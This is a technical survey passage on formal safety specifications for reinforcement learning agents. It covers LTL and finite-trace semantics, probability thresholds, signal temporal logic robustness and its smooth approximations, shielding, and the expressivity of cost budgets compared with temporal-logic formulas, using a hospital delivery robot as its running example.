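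When a shift ends before the deadline in a bounded formula such as R3, whether the formula is true can depend on which next operator it uses. Suppose the warning sounds five steps before the end of a shift and the robot does not reach the charger in that time. With the ordinary next operator, R3 is false because the robot has not reached the charger by the end. With the *weak next* operator, which is true at the last step whatever formula it applies to, R3 is true because the deadline had not yet passed. Which result is right depends on what happens after the shift. The missed charge may not matter if a technician collects the robot, but it does if the robot starts another shift.

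An alternative is to turn the finite run into an infinite one. Alpern and Schneider repeat the last state forever, while Manna and Pnueli also allow padding with dummy events. If the last state repeats, R4 again depends on where the robot ends its shift. If the padding has no labels, every episode violates R4, because the robot never visits the charger again.

The software must also detect where a run ended. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on recorded runs with an explicit end marker, and uses the same marker throughout its training and evaluation software. It treats a run without the marker as incomplete and counts the formula as unsatisfied, even if the agent had broken no rule by then. This convention is cautious, but a reported violation rate can therefore include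 runs that were only cut short.

### From one run to a random agent

A formula applies to a single run, so a constraint on a policy also needs to specify how probable it must be that a run satisfies the formula, such as 1, at least 0.99, or as high as possible.

Suppose the hospital can choose between three policies. The first leaves the robot parked, so it always satisfies R1 but makes no deliveries. The second satisfies R1 in 99.5 per cent of shifts and makes 30 deliveries per shift, while the third satisfies it in 99 per cent and makes 40. If R1 must hold with probability 1, the hospital has to choose the parked robot. If R1 must hold with probability at least 0.99 and the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible, it will choose the third policy. If it only maximises the probability of satisfying R1, it will choose the parked robot.

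Requiring a formula to hold with probability 1 is slightly weaker than requiring every possible run to satisfy it. If the robot's wheels slip on a ramp with probability 0.1 at each attempt, it could in principle slip forever and never reach the charger. That run has probability zero, so F charger still holds with probability 1. But for a safety formula in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the two requirements are equivalent. Any violation appears in a finite prefix, and every finite prefix that can occur has positive probability, so a single possible violation brings the satisfaction probability below 1.

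A specification can require an agent to satisfy a safety formula with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.99. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximises its expected reward among the policies that meet this requirement. As with a cost budget, the agent has no incentive to be safer than the threshold requires if violations earn more reward.

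How strict a threshold is also depends heavily on the length of the run. If the robot has a one in 100,000 chance of slipping into the stairwell at each step, it satisfies R1 with probability 0.99 over a shift of 1,000 steps. Over 100 such shifts the probability falls to about 0.37, and over an endless run it is zero. An endless run can meet a threshold of 0.99 only if the risk per step shrinks towards zero. A designer who writes G ¬stairwell and 0.99 should therefore say whether the 0.99 applies to a shift, a year or the robot's whole life.

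When a specification has several rules, its designer also has to decide whether to set a probability threshold for each rule or a single one for all of them together. If R1, R2 and R3 each hold with probability 0.99, all three hold together with probability at least 0.97, because their chances of violation add up to 0.03 at most. Requiring all three to hold together with probability 0.99 is stricter.

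Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, train agents to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL specifications, defines the optimal policy in the same way. This objective still applies when no policy is certain to satisfy the formula, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety. If the best achievable probability is 0.6, the optimal policy violates the formula in 40 per cent of runs.

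This form has no separate reward, so the formula has to describe the task as well as the safety rules. Manna and Pnueli warn that in ordinary programming, if a specification requires only that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, a program that never lets either use it is correct. The parked robot satisfies R1 for the same reason. Adding G F delivery would rule out the parked robot, but a single satisfaction probability would then not distinguish failing to deliver from entering the stairwell.

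### What LTL and automata cannot state

LTL can count up to a fixed number. For example, ¬F(stairwell ∧ X F(stairwell ∧ X F stairwell)) permits at most two steps in the stairwell. But LTL cannot count in cycles. No LTL formula over the single proposition *broadcast* can require the robot to broadcast its position at every even step while leaving it free to broadcast or not at odd steps.

Wolper proves that no formula can express this rule. He points out that the obvious attempt, which requires a broadcast at step 0 and then strict alternation between broadcasting and silence, wrongly rejects a robot that broadcasts at every step. His proof uses runs where the robot broadcasts at every step except one. He shows that a formula with n next operators has the same truth value on all such runs where the silent step comes after step n. This is because a next operator moves the evaluation forward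 by only one step, while "always", "eventually" and "until" cannot measure the length of a stretch of identical steps. A formula with 20 next operators therefore gives the same result whether the silence comes at step 21, which the rule allows, or at step 22, which it forbids.

A finite automaton can check the rule. It has a fixed number of states and reads a run's labels one step at a time. Here it needs only three states, two that alternate between "broadcast required" and "anything allowed", and a third for a violation. According to *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026), LTL can express exactly those properties of infinite runs that finite automata can recognise without this kind of cyclic counting. The restriction also applies to finite runs, where De Giacomo and Vardi note that LTLf cannot express that a run has an even number of steps.

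This limit depends on which labels are available. If the robot's state includes a clock with a label that is true at even steps, the rule can be written as G(even → broadcast).

Finite automata can check that something happens at every second step or every seventh, but *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages* (2016) proves that they cannot check that it happens periodically with some unspecified period. They also cannot check what fraction of the time something is true in the long run.

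To see why, suppose an automaton with N states could check that the robot is in radio contact for at least half of all steps in the long run. It should accept a run that alternates forever between k steps with contact and k steps without, where k is greater than N, because the fraction with contact is exactly one half. Each stretch without contact has more steps than the automaton has states, so the automaton must enter some state twice during it. Repeating the steps between those two visits lengthens the stretch and returns the automaton to the same state. Whether the automaton accepts an infinite run depends only on which states it enters infinitely often, so it still accepts if every stretch without contact gets the same extra repeats. But enough repeats bring the fraction below any level above zero, so the automaton accepts a run it should reject.

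*Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (2009) proves a general version of this result. For both long-run averages and discounted sums, the runs whose value is at or above a threshold can form a set that no finite automaton recognises. The 2010 version of the paper gives an exception for discounted sums where no run has a value very close to the threshold. Later steps count for less and less, so after some fixed number of steps, the remaining ones can no longer move the total to the other side of the threshold. This exception is of little help with a typical discounted cost. If costs of 0 and 1 can occur in any order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the possible totals fill the whole range and leave no gap around a threshold inside it.

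Extending the logic is another option. Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, add an operator Gᵖ to LTL, where Gᵖ φ is true if

lim inf (1/n) × (number of the first n steps at which φ is true) ≥ p as n → ∞.

If a fraction never settles down, the lower limit, lim inf, uses the lowest level it keeps returning to. The formula G⁰·⁹⁵ contact requires the robot to be in radio contact at least 95 per cent of the time.

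This extra expressiveness can make the agent's task harder. Forejt and Krčál describe a network service that must go down for maintenance infinitely often but still answer queries with a long-run frequency of 1. The service can do both only by scheduling maintenance less and less often, and no fixed amount of memory is enough to follow that schedule.

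## Measuring how serious a violation is

An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so a robot that brushes a person's sleeve and one that knocks the person over can get the same verdict. Donzé and Maler object in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) that a limit such as x ≤ c does not distinguish a value barely above c from one far above it. A missed deadline likewise counts the same whether the event came a moment late or never. Measurements are noisy and the limits are often estimates, so a slight change to either can erase a narrow violation.

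*Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, replaces true-or-false labels with inequalities over measured quantities, such as distance − 2 ≥ 0. Its temporal operators also have time bounds. F[0,20] means "at some time in the next 20 steps", so R3 no longer needs 20 nested next operators.

A run either satisfies or violates an STL formula, and its *robustness* is a number that measures how far it is from the borderline between the two. Fainekos and Pappas proposed this measure in 2009 in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*.

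### From a margin to a score

At each step, the margin of an inequality f(x) ≥ 0 is the value of f. Donzé and Maler define the robustness of longer formulas from these margins.

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(xₜ) |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest robustness of φ from step t + a to step t + b |
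| F[a,b] φ | the largest robustness of φ over the same steps |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each step in the window, the smaller of ψ's robustness there and φ's lowest robustness until then; the score is the largest of these |

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. Donzé and Maler also state that if the score is r, the verdict stays the same as long as every margin changes by less than |r| at every step. For example, a robot that keeps at least 2.3 metres from people under a 2-metre rule still satisfies the rule if its distance sensor is wrong by less than 30 centimetres.

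### Thirty near misses or one

Under R6, passing people closer is worse. One way to make this precise is "always stay at least 2 metres from people", or G(distance − 2 ≥ 0). Suppose run A spends 30 steps at 1.9 metres from someone, and run B spends one step at 0.2 metres. Both robots otherwise stay well away from people.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bad steps | 30 | 1 | B |
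| Total shortfall below 2 metres | 3.0 | 1.8 | B |
| Robustness in metres | −0.1 | −1.8 | A |

Run B is better by either sum because its violation is short. Run A's thirty shortfalls of 0.1 add up to more than run B's single shortfall of 1.8. Robustness takes the minimum, so the other 29 bad steps in run A don't affect its score.

A sum suits harm that builds up over time, such as noise beside a patient's bed. The margin is better for harm that depends on how close the robot came to a single bad event. At 0.2 metres, a person who shifts their weight may touch the robot, whereas at 1.9 metres they would have to take a step or two. If R6 is meant to prevent collisions, run A is better.

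A designer can get the same ranking from a sum by making the cost grow faster than the shortfall. If each step costs the square of its shortfall, run A costs 0.3 and run B costs 3.24. But duration still counts, so run A would be worse than run B if it spent more than 324 steps at 1.9 metres. Under robustness, no number of such steps would make run A worse.

### What the worst moment leaves out

Another drawback of robustness is that it ignores how long a violation lasts. A robot that spends 500 steps at 0.2 metres from a patient has the same robustness as run B, although few hospitals would consider the two equally bad.

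The robustness of "eventually" has a similar limitation because it depends only on the best moment in the time window. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that should become positive within a window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a brief spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same maximum value, so they have the same robustness, even though a small delay would make the third miss the deadline.

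Their remedy is a second score, *time robustness*, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. Suppose the hospital robot has 20 steps to reach the charger and stays there once it arrives. Arriving at step 5 leaves 15 steps to spare, while arriving at step 19 leaves one. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) instead adds averaged versions of the temporal operators, so that the score itself reflects timing.

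The severity score also depends on the choice of units. Suppose the robot must keep 2 metres away and drive no faster than 1 metre per second, but it passes someone at 1.5 metres while driving at 1.3 metres per second. The margins are −0.5 and −0.3, so "and" gives −0.5, the distance margin. If an engineer records speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes −1.08 and determines the score instead. Changing the units changes the severity but not the verdict. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem and notes that the choice of units can also affect how efficiently an algorithm finds violations.

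One way to compare margins measured in different units is to divide each by its threshold. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm working beside a person. The arm must stay at least 0.10 metres from the person, and within 0.30 metres it must move no faster than 0.25 metres per second. After the division, being one centimetre too close counts the same as moving 2.5 centimetres per second too fast. Treating these violations as equally serious is a judgement about harm, and nothing in the logic shows that it is the right one.

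The third drawback is that a minimum is hard to optimise. Many algorithms improve a run by following the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a small change at each step, but with a minimum, usually only one step affects the score. Run A is even harder to improve because 30 steps tie for the minimum. Moving the robot back to 2 metres at 29 of them still leaves the robustness at −0.1.

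### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Researchers have responded by replacing the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. A common choice is *log-sum-exp*, which approximates the maximum of m numbers by

(1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₘ)),

where a larger β brings the result closer to the true maximum. Reversing the signs of the inputs and of the result gives a smooth minimum. At β = 10, run A's score falls from −0.1 to about −0.44, and each of its 30 bad steps has an equal share of the gradient. Duration now counts, though only weakly, since 3,000 such steps would give about −0.90. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, describe a common practice in deep learning of starting with a smoother approximation and sharpening it as training proceeds.

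The log-sum-exp maximum is never below the true maximum and can exceed it by up to (log m)/β. A formula with "eventually" or "until" can therefore have a positive smoothed score on a run that violates it. Damera and colleagues show this with their robot arm, which must stay out of a zone reserved for the person until it has picked up a part. The arm briefly enters the zone too early, so the true robustness is −0.050, but the log-sum-exp score is +0.023. In a separate test with a simulated wheeled robot, an optimiser using log-sum-exp accepted a path that went 5.8 centimetres into a forbidden region.

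In *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) avoid such errors with approximations that never exceed the true minimum or maximum. A positive score then guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. Subtracting the largest possible error from the log-sum-exp maximum also gives this guarantee.

Neither fix prevents harmless steps from taking up most of the gradient. In the tests by Damera and colleagues, the arm is inside the zone for 18 or 19 samples and then waits at a safe position nearby. As the task lengthens from 10 to 80 seconds, the wait grows from 287 to 3,787 samples, and the violating samples' share of the gradient weight under the corrected log-sum-exp falls from 0.22 to 0.04.

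An alternative based on a function called sparsemax gives zero weight to every sample beyond a certain distance from the minimum or maximum. The violating samples keep all the weight however long the task is, and the score never exceeds the true robustness.

The drawback of sparsemax is that its scores are conservative. The arm's score is −0.220 instead of −0.050, and an optimiser that requires a positive score will reject some runs that narrowly satisfy the formula. In 3 of 32 trials with 40-second tasks, the optimiser never met the sparsemax constraint. These experiments adjusted planned movements in a simulator, so they don't show how much sparsemax would help an agent that learns by trial and error.

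### Learning from robustness

Using robustness as a reward raises two problems. Standard algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, but robustness is a minimum or maximum over the run. Robustness also depends on the past, which the current state may not record. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) was an early attempt to learn from STL formulas in an unknown environment.

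In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) addressed both problems for a class of time-bounded formulas. Q-learning estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. They replaced the state with a short history, which increased the number of states from 16 grid cells to 676 possible three-step histories. They then dropped the logarithm from log-sum-exp, leaving a sum of exponentials that the agent can collect as rewards. For an "always" formula, the reward at each step is −e^(−βr), where r is the robustness of the inner formula over the recent history.

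In the harder test run by Aksaray and colleagues, an agent had to visit each of two regions at least once in every window of two time units. After 2,000 training episodes, a policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6 per cent of 500 test runs, compared with 73.2 per cent for a policy trained on satisfaction alone. They explain that robustness gives partial credit for near misses, so the training signal reflects whether the agent is getting closer. The result is about learning speed, since no policy can satisfy the formula more often than one that maximises the probability of satisfying it.

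Their theoretical guarantee is less convincing. The proof assumes that dropping the logarithm does not change which policy is best, which is not generally true when outcomes are random. At their setting of β = 50, a violation of 0.1 has a cost of about 148 and one of 0.2 has a cost of about 22,000. A policy that violates an "always" formula by 0.1 in every run would therefore beat one that violates it by 0.2 in one run out of 100 and is comfortably safe in the rest.

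Even exact robustness can mislead when averaged over runs. Suppose robots must stay at least 2 metres from people. One robot always keeps 2.1 metres away, while another keeps 3 metres away in half its shifts but comes within 1.8 metres in the others. Their average robustness is 0.1 and 0.4, so the robot that breaks the rule in half its shifts scores higher. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai maximise the probability of satisfying the formula in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). Their agent's memory is an automaton with clocks, which tracks progress through the formula and the time since important events.

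One experiment compared automaton agents with agents that had robustness as their reward and either a list of past measurements or a recurrent neural network as memory. The tests used five simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. When the formula included a 30-step deadline, the automaton agents satisfied it in nearly every run, while the others did much worse than they had without the deadline. The methods differed in both memory and reward, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. A version of the automaton that ignored margins had similar satisfaction rates but usually lower robustness.

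*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) uses neither robustness scores nor stored history. It first turns the formula into a tube, a region of allowed states that changes over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The agent observes the time, and its reward depends on its distance from the tube's boundary. But the agent maximises a sum of these rewards, so it can still gain by leaving the tube briefly if it collects enough reward inside it later.

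### Enforcing STL during training

All these agents can break the rule while they learn. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) combines a robustness reward with a controller that corrects unsafe actions during training. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) presents a method that satisfies a time-bounded task with at least a chosen probability in every episode, including the first. The method requires a finite set of states and some knowledge of which transitions are likely.

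*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces STL tasks in continuous spaces, including visits to moving targets. The reward covers only the agent's main job, and a separate controller, a kind of shield, makes sure the agent satisfies the formula. The controller puts the required visits in order and calculates how much time the agent can spare before each one. Suppose a robot that covers 1 metre per step must reach a charger 30 metres away within 40 steps. If the charger can move away at up to 0.2 metres per step, the robot may have to travel 38 metres, so it has two steps to spare.

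At every step, the learning algorithm proposes a velocity. The controller adds the smallest correction that keeps the spare time from running out too quickly. If the robot's speed limit makes this impossible, the controller relaxes the requirement as little as it can.

Yüksel and colleagues tested the method in two simulations where the agent had to reach and monitor a goal region. Each episode lasted 300 steps, and they averaged the learning curves over ten training runs. In the first simulation, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps:

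G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 ∨ charger 2).

In the first simulation, the agent satisfied the formula in 99.56 per cent of cases during training. In the second, it had to visit a moving charger in every window of 110 steps and stay with two randomly moving targets for 10 steps each, within separate time limits. It satisfied that formula in 95.2 per cent of cases. In both simulations the agent earned less reward than one trained without the formula, and it earned less in the second than in the first, because the visits took time away from its main task.

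These rates depend on the strong assumptions that the agent can immediately move in any direction and that the controller knows the top speed of every target and the largest possible disturbance. A hospital robot that has to turn before it can drive would need a different calculation. Yüksel and colleagues compare rewards only with those of an unconstrained agent, so the experiments do not show whether another constrained method would do better.

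They report that the failures were mainly late visits. Their theorem bounds the delay, but the bound depends on how far the controller had to relax its requirement, which a designer does not know in advance. In the satisfaction rates, a visit one step late counts as a failure, the same as one that never happens. Reporting time robustness as well would show how late the visits were.

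## What each form can and cannot express

A specification can express a requirement by separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, or by ranking all policies in the order the designer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies both senses for ordinary reward functions, which depend only on the current step.

A third definition, under which a specification only has to rank the best policy first, would be too easy to satisfy. A designer who already knows that policy can give a reward of 1 for each action it would take and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so it matters how a specification ranks the imperfect ones. For a constraint, the first definition is usually enough, because a policy is either within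 the limit or not. The second matters when the specification is also the agent's objective.

### A budget is a flat cut

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is a table of how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. The entry for state s and action a is

ρ(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen and alternates between the kitchen and the ward at every step. It can choose whether to charge in each place, which gives four deterministic policies. With γ = 0.9, its visits to the kitchen have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, and its visits to the ward have a total weight of 4.74.

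| Where the robot charges | Kitchen, charging | Kitchen, not charging | Ward, charging | Ward, not charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Ward only | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Kitchen only | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Both places | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |

A policy's expected discounted cost is the sum of each entry multiplied by the cost of that action in that state. If charging costs 1 and every other action costs 0, the four policies cost 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves this relation for rewards, and the same proof works for costs.

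Each table is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Zahavy and colleagues describe which points the policies of an MDP can reach. No entry may be negative, and the entries for each state must add up to the probability of starting there plus γ times the total weight of the transitions into it. These conditions are linear, so the reachable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, and randomized policies fill the space between them.

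For the charging robot, the polytope is a rectangle with the four policies at its corners. "Nowhere" is diagonally opposite "both places", and "kitchen only" is diagonally opposite "ward only". Policies with cost exactly d lie on a straight line through the rectangle, and the policies on one side of that line satisfy the budget. With more states and actions, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but it is always flat.

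This picture shows why the best policy within a budget is sometimes random. If the robot's charging budget is 2, the cut removes three corners of the rectangle and creates two new ones partway along its edges. At one of the new corners, the robot never charges on the ward and charges on 38 per cent of its visits to the kitchen. This random policy is the best one within the budget when the reward favours charging in the kitchen.

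### How many budgets a requirement takes

Now suppose the hospital wants the robot to charge in exactly one of the two places, because never charging drains the battery and charging at every stop makes the meals late. The acceptable policies are at opposite corners of the rectangle and the unacceptable ones are at the other two, so no straight line can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones.

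Adding rows of the table leads to the same conclusion. The rows for "kitchen only" and "ward only" add up to the same four numbers as the rows for "nowhere" and "both places", so under any cost function the two acceptable policies have the same combined cost as the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy costs at most d, each pair costs at most 2d in total, so at least one unacceptable policy also costs at most d. Abel and colleagues use the same pattern, which they compare to the logical operation "exclusive or", to show that no reward function makes only the two acceptable policies optimal.

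Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives general conditions for any finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies. They use the *convex hull* of a set of points, which consists of all weighted averages of those points:

- One budget can separate the two sets exactly when their convex hulls do not meet.
- Several budgets together can separate them exactly when no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones.

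For the charging robot, the hull of the acceptable corners is one diagonal of the rectangle, and the hull of the unacceptable corners is the other. These diagonals cross, so a single budget cannot separate the acceptable corners from the unacceptable ones. Several budgets together can, because neither unacceptable corner lies on the acceptable diagonal.

Miura shows that two rewards are enough, using an abstract version of this example with γ = 0.9. One reward gives 1 for the second action, which corresponds to charging, and the other gives −1 for it. The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, so the discounted number of charges must be between 2 and 8. That number is 4.74 or 5.26 for the acceptable policies and 0 or 10 for the unacceptable ones. In terms of costs, the hospital could set one budget of 8 for stops with charging and another of 8 for stops without it.

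When all the policies to be accepted or rejected are deterministic, several budgets together can separate the two sets, unless a policy in one set differs from a policy in the other only in states the agent never visits. This works because each deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope, and a corner is never a weighted average of other points in it. Policies that differ only in unvisited states have identical occupancy measures, so no budget can accept one and reject the other.

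This result shows what is possible in principle, but the number of budgets can be enormous. Miura's argument uses up to one budget per unacceptable policy, although a single budget often excludes many. For example, a robot with four possible moves in each of 12 rooms has about 17 million deterministic policies. Miura gives no algorithm for finding the budgets and leaves out the reward that a constrained agent would also be maximising.

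Random policies are harder to exclude. Suppose the robot flips a coin at every stop to decide whether to charge. Its occupancy measure is at the centre of the rectangle, halfway between those of the two acceptable policies. Even if the hospital objects to this random charging, budgets on these states and actions cannot exclude it without also excluding at least one of the acceptable policies.

A temporal-logic formula can exclude it:

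G(charge ↔ kitchen) ∨ G(charge ↔ ward),

where ↔ means "exactly when". Both acceptable policies satisfy this formula with probability 1. The coin-flipper satisfies it with probability 0, because sooner or later it breaks both patterns.

A robot could also flip a single coin at the start of its shift and then charge only in the place the coin selected. This robot satisfies the formula in every run, yet it has the same occupancy measure as the robot that flips a coin at every stop. The occupancy measure records how often each action happens in each state, but not how those actions combine within a run. As with R2, a cost can distinguish the two robots only if the state includes a record of the past.

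Changing the costs of individual steps also cannot make a large total disproportionately bad. A hospital might consider one shift with a cost of 1,000 much worse than forty shifts with a cost of 25 each, and want to penalize the square of each shift's total. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible with a cost function that depends only on the current step. If γ is at least 0.5 and two such functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, the totals under one are a rescaled and shifted version of the totals under the other. There are exceptions in environments where only some runs can occur, but finding a suitable function takes detailed knowledge of the environment.

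### Costs that fit only one building

The two budgets of 8 depend on how the charging robot moves. Suppose the hospital changes its routine so that the robot leaves the kitchen after one step and then stays on the ward. The discounted number of charges is now 1 for "kitchen only" and 9 for "ward only". Both are outside the range from 2 to 8 that the old budgets allow, so those budgets now reject all four deterministic policies. Raising both limits to 9.5 would fix this, but the designer has to know about the new routine to choose that number.

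The formula needs no adjustment. It still accepts the two policies that charge in exactly one place and rejects the other two, because it refers to the kitchen, the ward and charging, not to how often the robot visits each place.

In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible by some reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. They conclude that a designer who is unsure about the environment may be unable to write a suitable reward. If the designer has a complete list of possible environments, an efficient algorithm can find one reward for all of them or report that none exists.

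For a single environment, Abel and colleagues' algorithm computes the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It then solves linear equations and inequalities to find a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Requirements that a reward cannot express therefore also occur outside contrived examples, though random sets of policies may not resemble what designers want in practice.

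Some costs transfer between buildings. A cost of 1 for each time step the robot spends in the stairwell works in any building where the robot can recognise a stairwell, and the formula G ¬stairwell has the same requirement. Costs that a designer has tuned until they select the right policies in one building may not transfer. A formula can also cause problems in a new building, because "ward" may cover different rooms there or the layout may make the formula impossible to satisfy.

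### Ranking all the policies

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. For every pair, it proves whether one can produce all the policy rankings that the other can, in every finite environment. LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying a formula, and ordinary reward ranks them by their expected total discounted reward. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the results for reward also apply to expected cost.

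LTL and discounted reward can each produce rankings of policies that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues use a version of the charging example to show that LTL can rank the two acceptable policies equal first and the two unacceptable ones equal last. No discounted reward can produce this ranking, for the same reason that no single budget separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones.

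A small change to a policy always makes a small change to its expected discounted cost, but can make a large change to its probability of satisfying a temporal-logic specification. Suppose a robot operates forever and has a probability α of being in the stairwell at each step, independently of earlier steps. If each step in the stairwell costs 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the robot's expected discounted cost is α / (1 − 0.99) = 100α.

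| Probability α at each step | Expected discounted cost | Probability of never entering | Probability of not entering in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | almost 0 |

The cost shrinks as α approaches zero, but the probability of permanent safety stays at 0 for every positive α and jumps to 1 at α = 0. G ¬stairwell therefore ranks the perfectly safe robot first and all the others tied for last. No discounted cost can produce this ranking, because the perfectly safe robot's cost is the limit of the others' costs as α approaches zero. If the others all had the same cost, the perfectly safe robot would have that cost too. Subramani and colleagues prove the result with an agent that can never leave the bad state after entering it.

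This ranking may suit someone who wants a guarantee of permanent safety, because no policy with a positive risk comes close to meeting it. But an agent that learns from the satisfaction probability gets no credit for reducing its per-step risk a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 0.0001. The last column of the table shows that over a shift of 1,000 steps, the probability instead rises gradually as the risk falls.

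LTL has difficulty expressing matters of degree. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Its satisfaction probability is therefore 0 or 1, so at least two of any three such policies must tie. Suppose three routes wear the hospital floor by 1, 2 and 3 units per trip. A formula can separate the best or the worst route from the other two, but it cannot rank all three, whereas a cost equal to the wear can.

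Subramani and colleagues treat signal temporal logic as equivalent to LTL in their discrete setting, so their comparison does not include rankings by robustness. A robustness score for "wear stays below 4 units" would rank the three routes correctly, since their margins are 3, 2 and 1.

Two other forms fall between these extremes. A *reward machine* is an automaton that changes the reward function according to what has happened so far. Its memory is enough to rank the charging policies correctly, but its discounted totals still change gradually, so it cannot reproduce the jump at zero risk. *Limit-average reward* ranks policies by their average reward over an endless run. Events that happen only at the beginning don't affect this average, so a robot that visits the stairwell once on its first day ties with one that never does.

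A cost budget combined with a reward also produces a ranking, and no single reward can reproduce it. Consider three robots under a cost limit of 25:

| Robot | Expected cost | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 40 |
| Second | 0 | 39 |
| Third | 26 | 100 |

A designer who wants the most deliveries within the budget ranks the robots in the order shown, because the third is over the limit. If a penalty of λ per unit of cost replaced the budget, λ would have to be below 0.04 for the first robot to beat the second, since 40 − 25λ must be greater than 39. For the second to beat the third, λ would have to be above 2.3, so no penalty gives the designer's ranking. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward gives the same ranking as the constraint unless every policy is on the same side of the limit or the two quantities already rank all policies the same way.

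The sharp limit causes the conflict, not the use of costs, so combining a reward with a minimum satisfaction probability can cause it too. This combination is also more expressive than a formula alone. For example, if all three cleaning routes satisfy the safety formula, a reward for low wear can rank them. The result that LTL cannot rank three policies applies to agents whose whole objective is a formula, and has little relevance to agents that use a formula as a constraint.

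Subramani and colleagues also restrict their study to *stationary* policies, which choose an action from the current state alone, although many safety rules require memory of the past. They point out that if one form can't reproduce another's ranking of stationary policies, it also fails when policies can use the past, because it must still rank the stationary ones. The positive results may not carry over in the same way. Stationary policies with the same occupancy measure produce the same distribution of runs, so a sufficiently flexible ranking of occupancy measures can reproduce most of the other forms. Policies with memory can share an occupancy measure but produce different distributions of runs, as the robot that flips one coin per shift illustrates.

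The comparison by Subramani and colleagues does not cover how hard each objective is to optimise. They suspect that the most expressive forms, which rank arbitrary distributions of runs, cannot be optimised in general.

### Keeping a route open

Some requirements concern what the robot could do, whether or not it ever does it. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks, and their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. Similarly, a hospital might want the robot to always have a route to the charger. This differs from R4, which requires the robot to keep returning there.

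Suppose a robot must always be able to reach its charger, and it drives into a storeroom and works there for the rest of its run. If the storeroom door opens from the inside, the robot keeps the rule because it could leave for the charger at any time. If the door locks behind it, the robot breaks the rule, even though it visits the same places and takes the same actions. An LTL formula has the same truth value on both runs if their labels are the same, and a fixed cost function gives both the same total.

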